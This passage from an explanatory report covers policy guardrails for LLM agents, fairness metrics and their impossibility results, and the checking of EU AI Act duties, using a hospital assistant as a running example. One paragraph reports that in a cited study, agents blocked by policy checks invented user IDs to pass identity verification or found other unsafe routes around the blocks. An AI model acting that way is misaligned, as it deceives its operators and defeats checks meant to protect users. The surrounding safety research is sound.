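| Response template | Replaces the model's text with text written in advance | Show the standard cancellation notice |

### How much of a policy can code enforce?

In their second study, Hong and colleagues applied this list to three policies. Two came with existing benchmarks: τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that also has airline customers, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. The third was a new policy for MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that work with electronic medical records. The researchers set aside sentences that only give information, and requirements that an agent's behaviour can't fulfil, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently.

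That left 126 requirements, and at least one of the six guardrails could enforce 93 of them (74%). These were 42 of the 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of the 18 for the car and 34 of the 57 for medical records. Of the 93, 88 (95%) needed only simple methods: API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation or response templates. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take more work to build.

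Surprisingly, many of these missing checks are basic. For example, the airline benchmark's tools let an agent cancel a flight that the customer has already taken, although the policy forbids it. The policy document contains two warnings that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026).

The medical figure matters most for a hospital, but it has the weakest basis. Language models wrote the whole policy. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated version of the hazard analysis that Doshi and colleagues carried out for a calendar agent then generated 5,138 candidates. After sampling, merging and splitting, 38 of these were added to the policy. No clinician reviewed them, though the researchers removed some requirements that were infeasible with the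 available tools. Hong and colleagues automated the steps to keep their own hopes out of the policy, and they warn that it may not match what practitioners would demand.

They consider 74% a conservative lower bound, since other kinds of guardrail may exist. But the percentage isn't weighted by the harm each requirement prevents. If the hospital enforced three quarters of its requirements but not the limit on wrong doses, the assistant would still be unsafe.

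### What still needs a model's judgement

The requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups. Some concern *persona and style*, such as a rule that a medical assistant must remain neutral and avoid medical judgements. Others forbid *hallucination*. For example, the airline's agent may provide only information from the user or its tools. The hospital's dose limit also belongs here.

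A third group requires the agent to *follow a procedure* in conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before asking about the trip. Temporal logic can specify the order of tool calls, but questions in a chat are text, not tool calls. The last group depends on *common sense*. The airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge whether "this is outrageous, what are you going to do about it?" counts as asking.

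For all four, Hong and colleagues recommend learned guardrails, which they call neural guardrails. A second language model could, for example, compare each reply with the leaflet and block it if a dose seems wrong. It would catch many errors that code can't detect, but it would miss some and add to the cost of each reply. A learned guardrail can only make a violation less likely, whereas a symbolic guardrail can guarantee that the rule as written is followed.

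### Changing the rule to make it checkable

Some requirements that code can't enforce become enforceable if people are willing to change them. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing the compensation rule with one that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can enforce this perfectly, but a customer who writes "I want my money back", or who uses the word in a sentence, would get nothing. The new rule also governs only the tool, so the agent could still promise compensation in its text.

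A stricter proposed design enforces the order of questions by dividing the conversation between separate agents. The agent that handles trips starts only after another agent has collected the customer's details. This guarantees the order, but the company has to rebuild the application, and a customer who gives everything in one message may still have to go through the stages.

The hospital could do something similar with its rule that a patient who reports leg pain after surgery should be given the ward's phone number and a nurse should be alerted. The date of surgery is in the records, but recognising a report of pain in a patient's own words takes judgement. A stricter rule would put the ward's number at the top of every reply to anyone who had surgery in the past six weeks, whatever they wrote. Code could enforce that without interpreting the message. However, patients who only asked about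 parking would also see the number, and some of them would stop noticing it after several replies. Alerting a nurse to every message from these patients would produce far too many alerts, so the alerts would still need a classifier.

A narrower rule could trigger only on listed words such as "leg", "calf" and "swollen". It would produce fewer needless warnings, but it would miss a patient who wrote that her shin felt tight. The hospital should probably choose the broader rule, since showing an unnecessary phone number does a patient very little harm. If a rule cancels appointments or withholds answers, however, triggering it unnecessarily could do real harm.

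### Do the guardrails get in the way?

Checks might keep an agent from doing its job. In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran the three benchmarks with and without symbolic guardrails. A language model played the user, and the agent's instructions always included the full policy. In the runs without guardrails, the same checks silently recorded violations without blocking anything. For the medical records benchmark, the researchers also had a language model write 50 tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

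| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every test. This follows from the design, because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The rates also cover only the requirements that code can enforce. More interestingly, agents completed at least as many tasks with the guardrails as without them. When a check blocked a call, it returned a message explaining which requirement the call had broken, and the agent could often find a permitted way to finish.

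The evidence that the guardrails cause no loss is stronger than the evidence that they bring a gain. The improvements were statistically significant for the car and for medical records, but not for the airline's 50 tasks, where the guardrails added only one completed task with GPT-5. The researchers could afford few repetitions because one benchmark run cost about $80. Both models are also well behind the current ones, which probably break fewer rules.

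The medical guardrails covered only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Another was already in place. The remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers did not have, such as the right units for different medicines. A hospital's pharmacists could supply this knowledge, but writing such rules would take much more work than writing one that checks who owns an appointment.

In another version of the medical test, the agent wrote its own general web requests to the records system, and 39% of tasks had a violation. Restricting the agent to eight specific tools reduced this to 23%, before the researchers added any guardrails. Removing an ability the agent doesn't need can be as useful as checking how the agent uses that ability.

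A system can also follow all of its encoded rules and still break the policy if someone encoded a rule wrongly or forgot one. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, therefore measures violations with handwritten rules that are separate from the ones the system enforces. The handwritten set was also incomplete at first, and after an audit the researchers added two rules to the original nine for the benchmark's retail shop.

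*The Verifier Tax* (2026) also tested agents on τ-bench, checking each proposed action against the policy before it ran, but its results were less favourable. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. The checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they invented user IDs to pass the identity check or found other unsafe routes. The checking also made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that users usually pay for.

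The two results are hard to reconcile fully because the models and the checks differed. What happens after a call is blocked may partly explain the difference. An agent can recover if it learns why the call failed and has a permitted alternative, but if it is only permitted to give up or ask a person, a model trained to finish tasks may look for a way around the block.

In the guarded airline tool, the agent supplies a customer's ID, and the code compares it with the ID of the ticket's owner. This check is unreliable if the agent invents the ID, so the hospital's code should take the patient's identity from the login, which the model can't alter.

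### Can a model do the translating?

The researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote their guardrails by hand. A hospital with hundreds of pages of policy would want a language model to write its guardrails. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field, citing a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language were correct in meaning.

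The figure comes from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. They gave models an English description of a puzzle, such as a robot that has to gather all the balls in one room, and asked them to translate it into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem states a starting situation and a goal, and a program called a planner works out the steps. Two correct translations can look quite different, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to check whether two PDDL files describe the same problem.

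GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, and in 94.4% a planner could solve the resulting problem, but only 24.8% of the translations described the puzzle in the text. In about 70% of cases, then, the translation was valid and solvable but wrong, and the planner would have produced a correct plan for a different problem. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on this task, reached 34.2%.

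These numbers are weak evidence of how often a current model would mistranslate a hospital's policy. The models date from 2024, and the puzzles involve stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting tiles. Many of the errors came from models not following the given version of the puzzle, for instance by adding labels for types of object that it doesn't use, and scores rose considerably when the researchers disregarded these labels. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. The finding that applies to other tasks is that a translation can run and still be wrong.

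Dantas and colleagues call the consequence false assurance, because a checker using a wrong formula can report no violation when there is one. For example, a model might translate the hospital's sentence about cancellations into a check that the word "yes" appears somewhere in the conversation. The code would run without errors and pass a quick trial, but it would let the assistant cancel the appointment of a patient who had said "yes" when asked whether she was over 18.

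Newer results are better, at least for short policies. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules for blocking tool calls in a single step. The rules gave the expected verdict in 32 of the researchers' 33 handwritten test cases. But the paper tested only one policy, the policy came from a public benchmark that may have been in the model's training data, and 33 cases can't cover every combination of circumstances.

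The difficulty depends on the source text. Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026), in *Assistants, Not Architects*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to write machine-readable descriptions of data-centre equipment and software. Its hardware descriptions matched a human expert's almost perfectly. For eleven software systems, it stated 45 properties, of which 20 were wrong, and missed 22 that the expert had listed. Hardware specification sheets give definite quantities, but hospital policies are more like software documentation, which is full of conditions and exceptions.

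The expert also missed 14 correct properties that the model found, which supports Sahu and colleagues' recommendation that a model draft and a person verify. *PolicyGuard* (2026) instead has another model check each drafted checklist against the policy for omissions and for demands that the policy doesn't make. That will catch some errors, but both models may misread a sentence in the same way.

The hospital could sensibly have a model draft the rules and have the staff who own the policy write the test cases without looking at the draft. The cases should include cancellations that the code must allow, since a rule that blocks every cancellation would pass a test made up only of forbidden cancellations.

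### When the policy is a law

Legal texts are harder to turn into enforceable rules because drafters often leave terms open on purpose. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set the technical duties for high-risk systems, into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. Software checks some criteria before a release, some at release and the rest while the system runs, and it records each result with the article it relates to. The EU has since postponed the duties in these articles to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

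Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number. Paul and Nandy test the system with a set of attacks and require the share it withstands to reach a threshold:

*τ*_deploy = max(*τ*_floor, *τ*_baseline − *δ*)

Here *τ*_baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, *δ* is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and *τ*_floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or a standard. Suppose a provider claimed 95%, tolerates a drop of 3 points and works in a field with a floor of 90%. Its threshold is then 92%. The software stores all three inputs with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

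This makes the choice visible, but it doesn't show that 92% is appropriate. A provider that claims less in its documentation gets an easier test, down to the floor, so what the rule legally requires depends mostly on the floor. The choice of attacks matters just as much, because a system that withstands 92% of weak attacks may still fail against stronger ones.

The substitution is bolder for bias. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". Paul and Nandy look at the system's answers instead, and measure eight features of how it frames them:

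- how positive the recommendation is
- whether it stresses risk or opportunity
- how much it hedges
- how strongly it directs the reader
- its reading level
- the density of its claims
- how often it adds disclaimers or refuses
- how many figures it gives

Testers send the same request many times, changing only a detail such as the user's age, income, region or gender. The system passes if no feature of the responses differs between the groups by a statistically significant amount.

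Such a test can find real problems. On one company's financial advice chatbot, it found differences in three of the eight features, most strongly in how the answers framed risk and how firmly they recommended a course of action. But a hospital assistant that appropriately used simpler words for a 13-year-old than for an adult could fail because the reading levels differed. An assistant could also pass while giving women medically wrong answers, if its answers to men and women had the same tone, length and number of figures. And because the test relies on statistical significance, which is harder to reach with small samples, a provider that tests less is more likely to pass unless the rule also sets a minimum number of requests.

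Other criteria stay much closer to the law. Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark on generated content, and software can check for one. But Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system and intervene. For some automatic decisions, Paul and Nandy accept the review of a sample if it is large enough to detect a stated fall in quality. A reviewer who reads the sample afterwards may notice that the system has got worse, but can't intervene in the decisions already made. A court might or might not accept that as effective oversight.

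Paul and Nandy compared their software with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The software reproduced all eight of the audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on a system that writes marketing texts. For the chatbot, it reduced the work from 72 hours to 18, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures it had flagged. The matching findings support the claim that the criteria capture what a careful auditor would look for, at least in two systems. They can't show that the auditors read the law correctly, and Paul and Nandy describe the failures as gaps relative to their own reading of the Act. Paul and Nandy also warn that a pass means only that a system meets the criteria somebody encoded.

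The criteria would help the hospital most with duties that concern a definite fact, such as whether a log exists or whether someone changed a document after the last assessment. The code can consistently apply a decision about what words like "appropriate" and "bias" mean, but the people responsible for the assistant still have to make that decision. For bias, they have to say which differences between patients matter and how large a difference is too large.

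## How can fairness be written as a measurable limit?

The hospital's language limit allows the false-block rates for English and Spanish speakers to differ by at most 2 percentage points. The hospital could instead have required its emergency filter to stop the same share of messages in both languages, to miss emergencies equally often, or to be right equally often when it stops a message. All four requirements sound fair, but a filter usually can't meet them all at once.

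### Five definitions

Three common definitions of fairness compare groups of people. In their formulas, *A* is a person's group, *Y* is the true answer and *Ŷ* is the application's decision. For the emergency filter, *Y* = 1 means a message describes an emergency, and *Ŷ* = 1 means the filter stops it and alerts the nurse.

**Demographic parity** requires the same decision equally often in each group:

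Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but it suits the emergency filter badly. If older patients report more emergencies than younger ones, a filter that stops the same share of messages from both groups must either miss some older patients' emergencies or needlessly delay some younger patients. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that an organisation can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. This can happen without ill will when there is little data on one group.

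**Equalised odds**, which Hardt and colleagues propose instead, compares only people with the same true answer:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

For *y* = 0, this means the false-block rate among harmless messages is the same in each group, and the language limit allows a difference of at most 2 points. For *y* = 1, it means the filter catches the same share of emergencies in each group. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the condition for *y* = 1. Equalised odds suits the filter because a nurse can usually find out later whether a message described an emergency. It is harder to apply to loans because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

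**Calibration within groups** applies to a score *S* between 0 and 1, such as an estimated probability:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s*, for every score *s* and group *a*

Of the messages that the nurse's screen shows as 70% likely to be urgent, about 70% should turn out to be urgent in each language. A score with this property is calibrated for both groups. Without calibration, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, whoever uses the score has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. But a calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. If the hospital gave every Spanish speaker the average risk for Spanish speakers, the score would be calibrated for that group but wouldn't help the nurse tell which of their messages were urgent.

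**Individual fairness** compares people rather than groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, show that group totals can match while the treatment of an individual is blatantly unfair. They require similar people to have similar chances of each outcome:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are two people, *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for *x*, *D* measures how much two such sets differ, and *d* measures how different the two people are for the task. For example, if two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances of a same-day appointment may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The definition suits tasks with an accepted measure of similarity, such as a scale of clinical urgency. Dwork and colleagues call finding such a measure one of the hardest parts of their approach, and there is no agreed way to measure how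 different two patients' free-text questions are.

**Counterfactual fairness** compares a person with the same person in another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as

P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a′*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

*X* is what the application knows about the person, and *U* is the unobserved background factors. The arrow means that a causal model changes the person's group from *a* to *a′*, along with everything the group influences. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who are no more likely than others to have accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges people of that race, even if it never records race.

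The weakness of this definition is that it requires someone to assume a causal model. In the loan example from *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), changing only the gender on a man's application doesn't show what the application would have said if he had been a woman, because gender also influences other facts about him. The definition suits loans and insurance better than medical advice, where a patient's sex can change the correct answer. For example, a reply about abdominal pain should raise the possibility of pregnancy with some patients and not with others.

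### Why the hospital has to choose

Chouldechova showed that four numbers for any group are tied together:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of a group's messages that describe an emergency. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of stopped messages that are real emergencies. The false-positive rate (FPR), or false-block rate, is the share of harmless messages that the filter stops, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of emergencies that it misses. The equation follows from counting, so it holds for any filter and for a nurse sorting messages by hand.

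Suppose, for illustration, that half of the messages from Spanish speakers are emergencies, perhaps because they phone about everything else, but only a fifth of those from English speakers are. Suppose also that the filter has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both languages.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Emergencies | 500 | 200 |
| Emergencies stopped | 400 | 160 |
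| Harmless messages | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless messages stopped | 100 | 40 |
| False-block rate | 20% | 5% |

The filter performs equally well for both groups on two of the measures, yet a Spanish speaker with a harmless message is four times as likely to have to wait for a nurse. Engineers could improve the filter until it blocked only 5% of harmless Spanish messages and still caught 400 emergencies. But then 94% of the blocked Spanish messages would be emergencies, compared with 80% of the English ones, so the PPVs would no longer match.

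The conflict also arises at realistic base rates. The emergency filter described earlier caught 18 of 20 emergencies and blocked 49 of 980 harmless messages, a false-block rate of 5%. If 4% of messages in Spanish were emergencies instead of 2%, the same PPV and miss rate would give a false-block rate of about 10%, which would break the language limit.

A dispute over COMPAS, a program used in American courts to score how likely defendants are to reoffend, made this problem famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups, meaning that their PPVs were equal. Chouldechova found that 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the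 white defendants. Because these base rates differed, equal PPVs meant that the error rates had to differ, so both sides' figures could be correct.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider calibration within groups and two balance conditions: people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

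Using different thresholds for different groups doesn't avoid the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a calibrated score. At a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the false-positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, and the false-negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 brings its false-positive rate to 26.9% and its false-negative rate to 26.6%, close to those of group A. But someone in group B with a score of 0.4 now gets a positive result, while someone in group A with the same score and risk does not. By Chouldechova's identity, group B's PPV also drops from 68.5% to about 54%.

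### What the impossibility results leave open

The theorems do not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. The hospital can choose by asking whom each error harms. A false block delays a patient and a miss may be fatal, whereas unequal PPVs mainly mean that the nurse finds more false alarms in one language than in the other. Error rates therefore matter more here than PPV. However, the hospital's language limit covers only false blocks. The hospital could meet it by making the filter less sensitive to Spanish, which would reduce false blocks but increase missed emergencies, so it also needs a limit on the difference in miss rates.

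False-positive rates can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's rate falls if more harmless people are counted, even when the same number are wrongly detained. At the hospital, if Spanish speakers started asking many questions about parking, which the filter never blocks, their false-block rate would fall while just as many of them waited for a nurse. The hospital could reduce this problem by comparing false-block rates only for messages that mention a symptom.

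The theorems also don't show that the gaps must be large. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive how much unfairness is left to distribute when a score is calibrated for the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(*G* = 1 | *Y* = 1) − P(*G* = 1 | *Y* = 0)]

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same true answer, and miscalibration is the difference in what a given score means in each group. Both are weighted averages. MSE is the score's mean squared error, and the bracket is group 1's share of emergencies minus its share of other messages. If the MSE is 0.10 and Spanish speakers (group 1) send 30% of the emergencies but 20% of the other messages, the total is 0.01, and halving the MSE would halve that total.

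A correction that leaves the score's accuracy unchanged can therefore only turn one kind of unfairness into another, and a correction that makes the score less accurate increases the total. This is a good reason to improve the filter before adjusting thresholds. However, unfairness in opposite directions cancels out in the sum, so the total can be small even when individual parts are large.

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues counted the combinations of error rates and PPVs that keep the gaps between two groups within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, many combinations met all three limits as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. This is compatible with an approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, under which the data must be close to one of the two exceptions only as the tolerance approaches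 zero.

Bell and colleagues also found fair selections of people in real data, though not always. For results in a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils were 40% and 28%, a fair selection existed for most list sizes. For results in the Ukrainian language, where the rates for girls and boys were only 4% and 11%, none existed. Rare outcomes generally left less room for a fair selection, which is a problem for a filter that looks for rare emergencies. Their method used the known outcomes to pick people, so it shows that a fair selection exists, not that a model could find it in advance.

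Base rates may change when people respond to a rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPVs can then both hold. This could matter for tax audits, where people decide whether to comply, but it is less relevant to medical emergencies, which patients don't choose to have.

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that whenever the data of two groups differ, even if their base rates are equal, a system can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another. Adding criteria to the list therefore won't settle whether a system is fair. Their standard is very strict, because the violated criterion may be one that nobody cares about, such as the average number of questions about parking. Still, the result is a reason to state which limits an application meets rather than call it "fair".

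### Text and images have no single right answer

Error rates make sense for the emergency filter because a message either describes an emergency or doesn't. But there are many good answers to a patient's question about a knee operation, and many good pictures of a doctor. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) therefore propose other measures for generated content in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, and demonstrate most of them on an image generator.

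For safety, they use the *safe rate*, which is the share of outputs that are not harmful when the system is given a defined set of prompts. They recommend setting a minimum safe rate for all harms together and another for each kind of harm. A system with an overall safe rate of 99% may still fail badly on a rare kind of harm. The rate also depends on how hard the testers tried to provoke harm.

For *diversity of representation* they use entropy, which is highest when all groups appear equally often:

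*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people in the outputs who belong to group *i*. To detect the *erasure* of a group, they compare how often the system fails on prompts that don't name a group, such as "a CEO", and on prompts that do, such as "a female CEO":

*r*_unspecified − *r*_specified ≤ *d*

A system satisfies this inequality as written even if naming a group makes the system fail much more often, because the left side is then negative. A specification should limit the absolute difference.

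For *stereotypes*, Hao and colleagues use an association score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI(*w*, *c*) = log[P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*))] / −log P(*w*, *c*)

The score measures how much more or less often a word *w* and an image feature *c* occur together than they would if they were unrelated. It is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together.

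A *counterfactual gap* is the difference in the rate of harmful outputs between matched prompts that differ only in the group, such as "a male lawyer walks in a restaurant" and "a female lawyer walks in a restaurant". The gap may not exceed *e* for any such pair. Finally, *metric equity* requires the application's main measure of success to be similar for all groups. For the hospital, this could be the share of patients who book the appointment they wanted. Unequal booking success can't be detected from a safe rate, since an assistant that refuses every request in Spanish produces no harmful Spanish replies.

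### What the image experiment found

Hao and colleagues removed sexual and violent images from an image generator's training data, as far as automatic labelling allowed. They then gave the generator 10,226 prompts, about half of them intended to provoke harm, and produced four images for each, 40,904 in total. Separate classifiers scored the images and labelled people's apparent gender. The researchers didn't report an overall safe rate or test metric equity.

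The generator produced little harmful content. Even images made from violent prompts scored low for violence. An automatic detector found no hate symbols, and neither did a human check of 100 images. As an illustration, Hao and colleagues set a filter to block the 5% of images that scored highest for sexual content. The threshold was only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the blocked images were probably harmless.

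| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entropy of apparent gender, prompts that name no gender | 0.31, more masculine |
| Entropy, sexual prompts | 0.24, more feminine |
| Entropy, violent prompts | 0.25, more masculine |
| Blocked by the filter, prompts that name no gender | 4.8% of feminine images, 3.1% of masculine |
| Blocked, all prompts that name one gender | 3.6% feminine, 3.7% masculine |
| Blocked, matched pairs of prompts | 1.2% feminine, 2.4% masculine |
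| Association of Arab countries with head coverings | 0.357 |
| Association of other countries with head coverings | −0.106 |

Entropy alone isn't enough to set a fairness limit because it doesn't show which group is overrepresented. The sexual and violent prompts had nearly the same entropy, but the sexual images showed more women and the violent images showed more men. Generating more women everywhere would therefore have made the sexual images less balanced. The values are also hard to interpret because Hao and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. An even split between two groups gives an entropy of 1 in base 2 but 0.30 in base 10. Masculine images were more common by only 11.5% in the neutral set, which suggests a fairly even split and a logarithm in base 10.

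The filter's results depend on which images are compared. Among images from prompts that named no gender, the filter blocked feminine images about one and a half times as often as masculine ones. In the matched pairs, it blocked masculine images twice as often as feminine ones. Hao and colleagues judge the matched result fair within a margin of 1%, but the gap is 1.2 percentage points. That gap is also an average over many pairs, while their definition limits the gap for every pair.

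The association score of 0.357 shows that the generator linked Arab countries with head coverings. It doesn't measure whether that link is demeaning or how it compares with what people in those countries wear, so Hao and colleagues suggest adding human judgement.

The experiment is an early demonstration on one model from 2023, and its measures depend on automatic labels that may be biased themselves. Hao and colleagues adapted the counterfactual comparison from earlier work on classifying text. Paul and Nandy's 2026 test of a financial chatbot also changes one detail about the user at a time, but it measures how the answers are framed rather than whether they are harmful.

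Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, object that a system without such disparities isn't necessarily fair. Equal outputs for every group achieve at most demographic parity, which few people regard as sufficient. They also doubt that editing a prompt creates a realistic counterfactual. A study that rewrites a question from Standard American English into African American English changes only the style, but real users from the two groups may also ask about different things. Matched messages are still an easy way for the hospital to find obvious faults, and it doesn't need a causal model to see a problem if the assistant recommends a doctor to "Maria" and rest to "Mary" for the same symptom.

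### Who chooses the groups, the measure and the gap?

Equal representation isn't always the right target. Anthis and colleagues note that people disagree about whether pictures of a "CEO" should show men and women equally or match the proportions in the user's country. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model drew criticism for showing soldiers and politicians of various races and genders in historical settings where nearly all were white men. Requiring a minimum entropy for every prompt would have encouraged this mistake.

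A formula can't settle such questions, so it matters who decides. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose their measure of similarity, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and want it to be public and open to revision. Bell and colleagues recommend discussing the choice with the people affected. They describe a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. The school may want to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils and also avoid overlooking those who badly need help. An organisation may sometimes even want a gap between groups, for example to give a disadvantaged group more of the available help.

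Broad groups can hide a problem within a smaller one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) examined every combination of race, sex and age group in the COMPAS data and traced the high false-positive rate among Black defendants to younger Black defendants in particular. At the hospital, a filter might treat Spanish speakers well on average but fail older ones who use regional words for pain. However, smaller groups make it harder to meet several limits together, because dividing groups further never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it, as Bell and colleagues show.

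The tolerated gap can be a difference or a ratio. If the filter blocks 5% of harmless messages in English and 7% in Spanish, the difference of 2 points means that Spanish speakers are 40% more likely to be blocked. If it blocks 0.5% in English and 2.5% in Spanish, the difference is again 2 points, but Spanish speakers are five times as likely to be blocked. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) expresses this as

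ratio = 1 + Δ/*a*

where Δ is the difference and *a* is the lower of the two error rates. The hospital could set both limits, but when errors are very rare the ratio may depend on a handful of messages. For serious harms a ratio is probably still worth watching, because a small difference in percentage points can hide a group that bears most of the danger.

### When nobody has recorded the group

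The hospital can usually tell which language a message is in, but it may not know the patient's ethnicity or disability. Leaving such an attribute out of the data doesn't make an application fair because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, other data often reveal it. Their method for correcting a classifier also requires the attribute.

Anthis and colleagues give the example of the Apple Card, a credit card managed by Goldman Sachs. Several married couples noticed that the wife had a much lower credit limit than her husband. The bank replied that it didn't base decisions on factors like gender, but a factor that correlates with gender could still have caused the gap. Ignoring an attribute is even less realistic with a language model, which can often guess a writer's age, gender and location from the text.

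One alternative is to estimate the attribute. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a LinkedIn system that weights errors by the probability that a member belongs to each group. Suppose the hospital's filter blocks three harmless messages from patients whose estimated probabilities of belonging to a group are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. These count as 1.5 false blocks for that group. Dividing 1.5 by the sum of the probabilities over all harmless messages gives the group's estimated false-block rate.

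The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, and patients may find it intrusive to have their ethnicity estimated, even if nobody sees the individual estimates. The hospital could ask patients to volunteer their ethnicity for evaluation only, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. Invented messages don't require recording anyone's group, because the testers decide who the imaginary patient is, but they can reveal only differences that the testers thought to write into them.

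## How can testing show that an application meets a requirement?

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 95% of the questions in a medical licensing exam correctly. The hospital wants to know whether an assistant built on this model would meet its limit of at most one dose error in 1,000 medication answers. The exam score can't show this, because the exam doesn't involve the hospital's leaflets, filters or patients.

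*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three levels. *Capability* tests examine the AI system and its technical parts, for instance how often it states something false. *Human interaction* tests examine what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe the false statement. *Systemic impact* tests examine wider effects, such as those on public trust in sources of information. A capability test can reveal a risk of harm, but whether harm follows also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

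Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Few of these evaluations tested anything beyond capability. Researchers have since run more tests with people, including the study by Bean and colleagues.

### A general score in a bank

The most direct comparison of general and domain-specific tests comes from finance. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested general-purpose learned guardrails on the risks that matter to investment firms. The researchers, most of them at Bloomberg, first used financial rules to write a list of unsafe content, which includes investment advice, market abuse and disclosure of confidential information as well as offensive language.

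In four exercises, testers then tried to make several financial question-answering applications break these rules. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the testers' 10,400 messages unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that a guardrail should let through. The researchers ran each guardrail once with its original instructions and once with the finance categories added.

| | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma |
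|---|---|---|---|
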